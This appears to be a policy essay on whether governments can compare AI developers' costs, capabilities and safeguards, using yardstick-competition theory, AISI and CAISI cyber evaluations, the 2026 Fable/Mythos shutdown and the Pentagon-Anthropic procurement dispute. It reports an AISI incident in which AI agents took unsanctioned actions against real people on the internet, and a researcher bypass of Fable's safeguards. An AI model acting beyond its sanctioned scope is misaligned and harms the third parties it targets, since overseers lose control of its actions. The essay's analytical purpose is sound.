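The government now pays each developer 55 on average instead of 70. If each developer's safeguard is worth 120 to the government, it gains 65 per developer, exactly as if it could see their true costs. It gained 50 when it dealt with one developer alone. The extra 15 comes from having both reports and could not have come from either developer's files alone. This is the best theoretical case for the cross-company view.

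The developers' costs do not have to be closely related. *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019) explains that even an arbitrarily small correlation typically lets a principal take virtually all of the rent. But the payments become extreme as the correlation weakens. If the two costs match with probability *m*, a developer that reports 70 has to receive 30/(2*m* − 1) more when its rival also reports 70 than when it doesn't. At 80% the difference is 50. At 60% it is 150, so the developer either receives 130 or has to pay the government 20. At 51% it is 1,500, and an honest high-cost developer risks losing 765 on a job that costs it 70. At 50% the rival's report provides no information about the developer's cost, so no set of payments can take the rent.

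### What the result needs

The calculation assumes that the government can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Armstrong and Sappington say that the regulation literature typically gives the regulator all the bargaining power, generally for technical convenience rather than realism. Because the theory assumes that power from the start, it cannot show that comparing firms creates it. Under Nash's even split, a government that knew the safeguard cost only 40 would still pay 80 for it.

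The scheme also needs firms that can bear a loss. An honest high-cost developer loses 40 one time in five, only because its rival has a low cost. *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante 2003) notes an earlier proof that full extraction fails if firms dislike risk or if there is a limit on what they can lose. By contrast, *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* (Faure-Grimaud and Reiche 2003), whose formulas give the same payments as this example, argues that large regulated firms have shareholders with many other investments and can survive substantial penalties. Its illustration is California's attempt to have $9 billion charged to electricity companies, but one of them, Enron, was already bankrupt, so the case offers little reassurance that firms can bear such losses.

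The scheme also depends on the government committing to its payments in advance. Once both developers have reported 70, the government knows that the work costs 70 and will be tempted to pay that instead of 80. A high-cost developer that sees this coming expects only 62 and turns the deal down. The government may also be tempted to pay 70 instead of 30 to a developer that reported 70 when its rival reported 40. A low-cost developer that lies can then expect 72, for a profit of 32, which is more than the 30 it could have made if the government had simply offered 70 without comparing reports.

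Repeated dealings make commitment harder because a firm that reports a low cost this year can expect tougher terms next year, which economists call the ratchet effect. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche prove that a regulator can overcome it without promising anything about future years if it can make the first year's stakes high enough. If the government in the example bought the safeguard three years running, a developer that reported 70 in the first year would have to receive 100 or pay 50, depending on its rival, so an honest high-cost developer could lose 120. If a firm cannot bear that loss all at once, the regulator needs a long-term contract that spreads the penalties over several years and stops the firm from leaving.

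The government also has to know how closely the developers' costs are related. Suppose it sets its payments for an 80% match, but the true figure is 60%. An honest high-cost developer then expects to be paid only 60 and refuses, while a low-cost developer that lies expects 50 and gains 10. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) lists this knowledge among the assumptions that critics find unrealistic. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2018) shows that a principal can still take the whole rent if it is slightly unsure of what firms believe about one another, but not if it is very unsure. In some of those cases the best it can do is offer every firm the same simple contract, which in the example means a flat 70 or a flat 40.

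The scheme can separate honest firms from liars only if a developer with a cost of 40 and one with a cost of 70 expect different things of their rivals. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, show that how often full extraction is possible depends on whether a firm's beliefs about others reveal its own cost. A developer whose cost is low because of a quirk of its own systems may expect exactly what a high-cost developer expects of the rest of the industry, in which case the agency can't use any bet on a rival's report to tell the two apart.

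### Hospitals, gas and water

Governments have tried the simpler forms of comparison in several industries. One of the largest experiments is Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, which Shleifer noted was very similar to his scheme. *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition* (Tangerås, 2002) describes how Medicare reimbursed hospitals for their reasonable charges until 1983, then began to pay a flat rate for each admission. The rate was based on the national average cost of treating patients with that diagnosis, adjusted for local wages and for whether the hospital was urban or rural. A hospital that spent less than the rate kept the difference.

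The average stay of Medicare patients fell by a quarter between 1980 and 1985, with no sign that hospitals were discharging sicker patients. Part of that fall may have come before the new system, so it is hard to say how much the comparison achieved. Some people feared that hospitals would save money by giving worse care, but a 1991 survey of the research found little direct evidence that they had. Medicare had every hospital's figures, but it could impose the new terms because it was also paying for the patients.

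The most relevant test of whether comparison gets firms to reveal their true costs comes from Japan, which had more than 200 gas suppliers, most with a local monopoly over small customers. From 1995 the government compared each supplier's reported costs with those of similar suppliers before setting its price. Suzuki (2008), in *Yardstick competition to elicit private information*, estimated what the suppliers' costs would have been if the regulator had known how much labour each of them really needed, and how well off producers and consumers together would have been as a result. If the comparisons were working, their actual combined welfare should have moved closer to that estimate after 1995.

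On average it did, and Suzuki concludes that the policy was "somewhat effective" in reducing suppliers' incentive to overstate their costs. But most of the improvement came from the first inspection. Suzuki attributes this to suppliers learning from that inspection where their costs stood in their comparison group, so later inspections put less pressure on them. The result depends on a model of the suppliers' costs and behaviour, since nobody can observe the fully informed regulator directly. Still, it suggests that a comparison is most useful when firms do not know how they compare, and that they can learn this from the regulator's own decisions.

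Kainou (2008), in *Quantitative Evaluation and Analysis of the Internal Price Gap*, reports that Japanese gas companies' prices still differed substantially after a decade of reforms. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in the cost of serving each area, in which case even a perfect yardstick would not remove it.

Britain's experience is similar. Productivity in electricity distribution grew faster in the late 1990s as the regulator tightened its caps on companies' revenue, but the gap between the most efficient companies and the rest widened. According to the consultancy Oxera (2018), the trade body Water UK wanted the water regulator, Ofwat, to rely less on comparisons between companies, partly because the data and modelling were uncertain. Several electricity distributors told the energy regulator, Ofgem, that it should compare them with the average company rather than the best.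 Companies that object may stand to lose money from the comparisons, but their objections may still be valid. Canoy and colleagues note that regulators often find it difficult to correct for how much different companies invested in the past.

The Netherlands had hardly tried yardstick competition when Canoy and colleagues wrote in 2000. The only Dutch use they knew of was in electricity distribution, and it was still partly a plan. They therefore looked abroad, and their remarks on American local telephone companies are the most relevant to AI. Technology in that industry was changing so quickly that the regulator would have had to revise the yardstick constantly. British water pipes change much more slowly than telephone exchanges did, and AI models change faster than either.

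### Could it work on AI developers?

Canoy and colleagues set four minimum requirements for yardstick competition: a failing market, comparable firms, private information that is related across firms, and figures that would stand up in court. AI developers clearly have private information, and some of it is probably related. They read the same research and hire from the same small group of people, so a safeguard that is easy for one is likely to be fairly easy for the others. But nobody has measured how closely their costs move together, and there is little data for an estimate because five developers have agreements with CAISI and new safeguards appear every year.

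Comparability is more doubtful. Google makes its own chips and runs a much broader business than Anthropic. With only five developers, the yardstick for each would be the average of the other four, so one unusual company could shift it a lot. Tangerås divides a firm's cost into a part common to the industry and a part peculiar to the firm. Comparison exposes the common part. If three developers report that they already run a certain filter, a fourth can hardly claim that the filter is technically impossible, but it might truthfully say that the filter would be unusually expensive in its own systems.

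Developers also compete with one another, unlike Shleifer's monopolies, but this does not rule out a yardstick. In *Regulating Oligopolistic Competition*, Yang and Zentefis (2023) work out the best policy for a regulator facing a few competing firms whose costs it cannot observe. The regulator only has to ask the firms for their prices, then cap each firm's price according to what its competitors charge, but it must also tax or subsidize some firms. The closest proposal for AI, *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gives the regulator a different power, which is to keep a model off the market until it meets a compliance threshold. In that paper, a single regulator faces several developers, each of which privately knows what releasing its model would be worth.

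CAISI and AISI set no prices, pay developers nothing for safeguards, and cannot stop a release. Armstrong and Sappington conclude that a regulator with fewer policy tools than goals will usually miss some of its goals "regardless of how well informed he is". The Pentagon can award contracts, and the European Commission can levy fines. Either might use a comparison of firms to decide what to demand, but the contract or the fine would make the demand effective.

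Commitment would be a problem in Washington too. The scheme requires developers to believe that the government will stick to an announced rule even when the rule makes it overpay one company or badly damage another's quarterly results. After the apparent reversal over British testing and the departures at CAISI, a developer could reasonably doubt that the officials who promised it 80 would still be there to pay. It could probably afford to lose 40 on a government contract, but it doesn't have to accept that risk while its dealings with the agency are voluntary.

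Even without special payment rules, a buyer could use the comparison to better estimate a developer's cost. Suppose the safeguard is worth 120 to the government, which has somehow learned one developer's true cost. If that cost is 40, there is an 80% chance that the other developer's is also 40. The government should then offer the other developer 40, which leaves the government 64 better off on average, compared with 50 if it offers 70. If the known cost is 70, it should offer 70 as before and be 50 better off. Averaged over both cases, the government is 57 better off, which is 7 more than without the comparison. The full scheme would have gained it 15. Relying on the estimate would also lose the government the deal one time in ten, when it offers 40 to a developer whose cost is 70.

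That gain still depends on a take-it-or-leave-it offer and knowing a cost that safety filings do not contain. The filings are better evidence of what is feasible, because they can show whether other developers have built a safeguard and how well it works. An official could use them to reject a claim that a safeguard is infeasible, but would learn much less about what to pay for it.

Canoy and colleagues also say that regulators who cannot tie money or jobs to a public body's performance can still compare such bodies and publish the results. This may work almost as well as financial rewards if the staff care about professional standards. Many people at AI companies care how their safety work compares with that of other companies, so publication might influence developers that an agency has no power to pay or punish. CAISI lost that option when it stopped publishing its evaluations.

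## What comparisons of AI developers can and cannot show

Regulators can compare water companies partly because the companies all measure cost in the same units. AI developers have no shared unit for danger or safety, so an agency that holds five companies' files still has to make the comparison itself. It can read the companies' reports or run one test on everybody's models. Reading the reports takes little effort, but they are hard to compare because each company uses its own methods. A common test allows a much better comparison, but it requires the developers' cooperation and often cannot distinguish between similar models.

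### Reports written by different rules

Suppose two developers each report the share of a set of hacking exercises that their model solved. The first allows one attempt at each exercise, while the second allows 12 and counts the exercise as solved if any attempt works. A model with a 20% chance of success on every attempt would score about 20% under the first rule and 93% under the second, because the chance of failing 12 times in a row is 0.8^12, or about 7%.

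Developers score cyber tests differently. The research group Epoch AI collected about fifteen sets of cyber results for *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). AISI's scores were averages over single attempts. OpenAI counted success within 12 attempts on one set of exercises and within 16 on another, and Anthropic allowed eight on a test of its own. OpenAI also rebuilt one set of exercises between its o3 and GPT-5 models, so its older scores are a poor guide even to its own progress. An agency could correct for much of this if developers filed the result of every attempt instead of a final score.

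Danger thresholds are harder to convert from one company's scale to another's. Under its framework, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". Each company writes its own framework, so an official who reads "High" in one filing cannot assume that another company would give the same model the same rating.

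The same problem affects comparisons of safeguards. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is decent evidence that OpenAI's safeguards improved, but no evidence that Astra is harder to misuse than Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's testers would try different requests, and nobody outside the two companies knows whose requests are harder to refuse.

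Incident reports may be the most misleading, because a developer that looks harder finds more incidents. Suppose two companies' models each misbehave once in every 1,000 runs. If one company checks 100,000 runs and the other checks 5,000, the first will find about 100 incidents and the second about five, so the more careful company will look 20 times worse even though their models misbehave at the same rate. To correct for this, an agency needs to know how many runs each company checked and how closely, but California's law does not require incident reports to include either.

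An incident at AISI shows what a usable count looks like. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in July 2026 it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Because one team set the task and examined every run, it could calculate a rate for each model and compare the rates, although with so few runs the differences would be very uncertain. AISI's security staff discovered the problem when they noticed unusual data transfers, so a laboratory that was not monitoring its network might have reported no incidents.

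An agency can compare developers' reports when the companies have used the same outside test. Epoch AI confirmed with the security firm Irregular that scores on the firm's CyScenarioBench were comparable between developers. Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs and its Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%, while Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed none. All four figures are public, so an agency doesn't need safety filings to compare them.

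### One test for every model

A common test has to give every model the same tasks, number of attempts and computing budget. Safeguards have to be off for all of them, because otherwise a model that refuses to hack looks the same as one that is unable to hack.

AISI has done this more openly than any other agency. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models that anyone can download with models that their developers keep private. How far behind the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was depended on the kind of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, it performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

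Equal conditions can also favour some models. AISI said it probably underestimated the downloadable models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI said it kept the token limit low so that results would be comparable over time, even though this understated what models could do. Newer models benefit most from a higher limit, so raising it could widen the measured gap between two companies without either changing its model.

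AISI's best-known test is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The first results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared in April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In July, Britain and the United States jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The table combines these results with those AISI published in May.

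| Model | Published in 2026 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | April | 0 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested (Anthropic) | April | 3 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version (Anthropic) | May | 6 | Shown only in a chart |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | May | 3 | Shown only in a chart |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July | 1 | 17 |
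| Leading US models, unnamed | July | 6 and 7 for the best two | 28.5 |

On this test, the first version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview tied with GPT-5.5, and the newer version did better. An agency that had tested only the first version might have told a negotiator that the two companies were even, and that advice would have been out of date within weeks. Developers keep changing their models, so testers have to record which version they used.

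A test can also become too easy to separate one developer's model from another's. By May, Mythos Preview was succeeding every time on the six longest of AISI's short tasks, and GPT-5.5 was doing so on five of the six. AISI therefore spent five months building a much harder test network, Zero Energy. It imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research and, unlike The Last Ones, has no deliberately planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its security design.

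In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models beat the network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI thought it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The success rates don't show which Astra model is better, but GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. It typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

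These results have some limits as a measure of real danger. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The error matters less for comparing the three models if all of them had the same head start. But all three came from OpenAI, so the results from AISI's hardest test do not show how companies compare. AISI expects to test other developers' models on it later. The computing would be cheap at $168 a run, but access may be harder to get, since Anthropic had declined to give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model a few months earlier.

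Two competent evaluators can also reach different conclusions about the same model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", but AISI saw it break into a hardened network in every completed run. The two may have meant different things by "hardened", or given the model different tools, budgets and starting positions. If an agency had Irregular's report on OpenAI's model and a result like AISI's for a competitor's model, it might conclude that the competitor was far ahead, even if the whole difference came from how the models were tested.

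Running such tests safely also takes money and staff. After its July incident, AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests and tightened its controls on internet access. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that AISI resumed most of its testing only around the start of October. So for about two months, the best-funded safety agency could not add to the part of its ranking that interests governments most. CAISI has far less money and would probably find a similar interruption harder to manage.

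### How many tasks it takes

Suppose an agency gives 100 tasks to models from two developers, and one solves 62% while the other solves 58%. A different 100 tasks might have reversed the order. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies with the choice of tasks. For the gap between these two scores, it is √(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.58 × 0.42/100), or about 6.9 percentage points, so the four-point gap is only about 0.6 standard errors.

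Researchers usually call a gap between two models statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which would happen by chance only one time in 20 if the models were equally good. The agency would need about 1,150 tasks per model for a four-point gap to reach that threshold. But if the true gap were four points, the measured gap would still be below the threshold about half the time. The agency would need about 2,350 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

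Few cyber tests are that large. AISI's full set of short tasks has 96. Among the public tests in Epoch AI's collection, ExploitBench has 41 tasks and ExploitGym has 898. CyberGym has 1,507, but the best models already score close to its maximum. Repeating the same tasks helps less than adding new ones, because a model that finds a task easy will probably solve it again.

The calculation treats the two sets of tasks as separate samples, as they would be if each developer had chosen its own. Giving both models the same tasks makes the comparison more precise. Suppose both attempt the same 100 tasks and get the same result on 86 of them. Of the other 14, the first model solves nine and the second solves five. The scores are still 62% and 58%, but the standard error of the gap falls to about 3.7 points because neither model could have been given easier tasks. About 330 tasks would then be enough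 for a four-point gap to reach the 95% level. An agency that only reads developers' reports cannot reduce the number of tasks needed in this way.

Large differences take much less testing to detect. If one model scored 70% and the other 50%, about 45 tasks each would be enough, even if the models were tested on separate samples of tasks. The Astra models were so much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking into Zero Energy that the difference is clear without a statistical test.

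AISI's May results for The Last Ones fall between these cases. The newer Mythos Preview completed six attacks out of ten and GPT-5.5 completed three, a difference of about 1.4 standard errors. If the models were equally good and the nine successes were split between them by chance, a gap at least this wide would appear more than a third of the time. AISI also had evidence from a second network, which Mythos Preview completed in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI pooled its whole collection and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the past trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. The intervals overlap a little, but Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at turning known flaws into working attacks.

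An official who tells a developer that a competitor's model scored four points higher on 100 tasks is offering very weak evidence, and the developer's researchers will know it. The official would have a stronger case if the competitor's model had completed a task that the developer's model failed on every attempt.

### What the public already knows

In cybersecurity, much of the ranking is already public. Anyone can read many of AISI's results by model name, look up scores on public tests, and combine them as Epoch AI did.

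The agencies still don't publish much of what they know. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, far more than it names in its cyber comparisons. In their July assessment, UK AISI and CAISI named the Chinese models but grouped the leading American ones together. The two agencies know which American model did best, but they reported the group's average instead, which was 28.5 steps completed of The Last Ones. CAISI took part after the administration had told it to stop publishing evaluations, so the halt evidently had at least one exception, for a report that showed a Chinese model was behind.

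Sometimes the agency's only advantage is that it has a result before the result is published. In February 2026, AISI estimated internally that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from the eight months it had estimated in November. It published the new figure in May. Until then, British officials could have negotiated knowing that a government test showed progress speeding up, although each developer would have seen some of that progress in its own models.

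### Fable and Mythos

The dispute that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 centered on whether they were more dangerous than other developers' models, which sounds like a question that a common test could answer.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Uren (2026) explained in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* that they were the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had far fewer safeguards and went only to a select group of cyber defenders. Fable 5 was open to the public, with guardrails that passed requests on hacking and several other sensitive subjects to a weaker model. Anthropic said that AISI had tested those guardrails for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that defeats all of them.

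Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a way round a safeguard and told Anthropic. The finding reached the government partly by chance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. He added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

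On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the public model. At one o'clock they set the 90-minute deadline for taking both models down. A source at the company told Axios that officials cited a "national security threat" but gave no details. Soon after five, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring Anthropic to get approval before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by ten that night it had shut both models off for everyone.

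Anthropic said that the ability shown in the report was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. Both statements could be true, because Anthropic was describing what Amazon's researchers had got the model to do, while the official was describing how capable the model was overall. A weaker model may well be able to do what the researchers demonstrated without being as capable overall.

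CAISI could have settled Anthropic's claim within days by giving Anthropic's and OpenAI's models the task in Amazon's report and counting the successes. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had shown the report, thought the government's response was well out of line with the report's contents. Her opinion supports Anthropic, but it doesn't show how GPT-5.5 would do on the same task.

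The official's claim was easier to check against public evidence. Epoch AI published its ranking on 11 June, the day of Jassy's call. It judged Mythos Preview clearly ahead at building attacks from known flaws, and Mythos 5 modestly better than Mythos Preview. It was much less sure that Mythos was ahead at finding the flaws. The official was probably right that Anthropic had the most capable model for at least some kinds of attack, and seeing this did not require a confidential filing.

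Officials also needed to know whether Fable's safeguards were weaker than those of other public models. The 1,000 hours of testing do not show this, since they cover one product and a narrower bypass could still exist. An agency would have to give equally skilled people the same time to attack each company's safeguards and compare how far they got. According to Herrera and Nolan, many AI security experts say that every current model can be jailbroken in some way. If so, finding one bypass in Fable did not by itself show that its safeguards were weaker than its competitors'.

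Transformer objected that the decision rested on no formal testing process or agreed threshold. A ranking of models would have supplied the testing process but not the threshold, because no test could have determined how much danger is too much. Even the most dangerous model on the market may be safe enough to sell, or the two most dangerous may both be too dangerous.

### Whose position a comparison would have helped

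If a government test had shown GPT-5.5 doing the same thing, Anthropic would have gained, because officials would have had to restrict OpenAI too or explain why they had singled out a company already in dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic was making this argument when it warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases. If only Anthropic's model had managed the task, the company would have lost its best public defence, which would have helped the government. Officials who kept the result private could have chosen to show it to Anthropic only if that helped them.

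That advantage would have been modest. Anthropic also had access to GPT-5.5, and the company said it had already confirmed that other models had the same ability. The Commerce Department also did not have to show that the two models named in Lutnick's letter were worse than any others, because the letter did not set a level of capability. The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat a user's exchange with an online model as a release of the technology behind it, and a lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument. But the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic complied within hours, before a court could have ruled.

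Amazon's report may not have been decisive. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials were already unhappy that Anthropic had widened access to Mythos beyond a list they had approved. Amazon's report perhaps gave them an occasion to do something they were already considering.

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington for talks, which had stalled by 16 June. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore the models and develop a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak is seriously dangerous. Both models returned on 1 July. If the government applied such a framework to every developer, it would have a common measure of safeguards, which it lacked in June.

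Comparison between developers played a more direct role in OpenAI's next release, at least in principle. The official who spoke to Axios said that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, which made one company's model the standard for the rest of the industry. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI had shown officials what the models could do and was limiting the launch at their request. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad release.

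Officials may have measured GPT-5.6 against Mythos during those 12 days, but they published no result. To contest the request, OpenAI would have needed to argue that GPT-5.6 fell below Mythos level, but the administration had never published a score that defined that level.

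## Playing suppliers off against each other in government purchasing

A government that buys AI models can take its money to a competitor, which CAISI and AISI cannot do. A comparison of developers should therefore be most useful in purchasing. In 2026 the US government was bargaining with the same few companies through two agencies. The Pentagon fought Anthropic over a contract term, while the General Services Administration (GSA), the civilian purchasing agency, negotiated prices with all of them. There is no sign that officials used a safety filing in either case.

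### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's two exceptions

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon was discussing whether to put Anthropic's model Claude on GenAI.mil, its general AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction on military use and allow "all lawful purposes". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both bans were already in the terms under which the military had been using Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which reconstructs the talks from emails and sworn statements.

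Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law predated what AI makes possible. It also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Officials replied that the limits of the two exceptions were unclear and that they could not negotiate each use with a company. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, made the broader argument that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

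By February 2026, each side's bargaining power in the dispute depended on its alternatives to a deal. The Pentagon's were poor because Claude was the only model on its classified systems, where it ran through the software company Palantir. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reports that a senior official conceded that replacing Claude quickly would be hard, because the other companies were "just behind" in specialized government uses. But the official also said that one of the three main rivals had already accepted the Pentagon's terms and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic.

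This is an example of playing developers off against each other, and Anthropic could not easily check the claim. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* cited a source in identifying xAI as the company that had agreed. Officials were confident that OpenAI and Google would follow, but people familiar with those talks said this was much less clear. The officials knew what xAI had said because they were negotiating with it, and no safety filing would have contained that information.

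On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors to choose from. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threat of compulsion fits badly with the remark about other vendors, because a buyer with a good alternative has little reason to force anyone to sell.

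Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, although Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the deal's "safety layer" was "safety theater".

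Michael was still negotiating with Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation. He sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that he thought they were "very close here", but they never signed. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (which by then owned xAI) and the start-up Reflection. Officials wanted to avoid depending on "any one single company or set of limitations", according to The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon’s terms*.

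| Step | What gave it force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for "all lawful purposes", autumn 2025 | Purchasing power | Anthropic dropped most restrictions and kept two |
| Claim that rivals would agree, February 2026 | Outside option | Anthropic kept both exceptions |
| Threat to designate or compel, 24 February | Legal authority | Anthropic refused publicly |
| Government-wide ban and designation, 27 February to 3 March | Legal authority | Agencies dropped Claude, and Anthropic sued |
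| OpenAI's deal, 27 February | Outside option | The Pentagon had another supplier, but not yet a working replacement |
| Seven agreements, 1 May | Outside option | The Pentagon got its terms from other companies |

If safety filings had played a part in the designation, they would most likely appear in the government's written justification for it, a four-page memorandum by Michael. The memorandum relied on Anthropic's terms of service, its conduct in the talks, its statements to the press, and a fear that the company could disable or alter its model during an operation. The California court found that Anthropic had no way to reach a model once it was deployed. The only comparison between developers that mattered in the case helped Anthropic, because the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model.

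### Why the threats did not move Anthropic

Anthropic could refuse because it had a good outside option. Its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. By May, according to The Next Web, its revenue was running at about $30 billion a year, so the contract came to around a third of 1% of sales. Refusing may even have helped Anthropic. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation and cited a message in which Amodei told staff that the public saw them as heroes and that their app was second in the App Store (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

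Anthropic told the California court that the full ban could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which is at least 20 times what the Pentagon was paying it in a year. In Nash's terms, the government was using this legal threat to try to make having no deal much worse for the company. The government still did not get the deal, perhaps because Anthropic expected to win in court, or because its leaders and staff valued the two exceptions more than the money.

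The fight may have affected the other developers more. Axios reported an acknowledgement that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three. If that worked, the government gained bargaining power by letting the rest see it punish one company, which required no knowledge of their models. But xAI had reportedly agreed before the designation, and there is no public evidence of what persuaded OpenAI and Google.

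In September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude and that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him saying that users of Maven, a military targeting and intelligence system, liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Michael was not a neutral judge, and the users may have been comparing a new ChatGPT with an old Claude. Still, by then the Pentagon was learning how the suppliers compared by using their products.

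### Where the dispute stands

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the courts have split. On 27 August the California court threw out one designation, along with the wider ban. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority said that the law covers a supplier that manipulates how its product works, whatever its motive.

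Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thought the full court would probably take it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The Pentagon can go on excluding Claude unless the full court rehears the case and rules for Anthropic.

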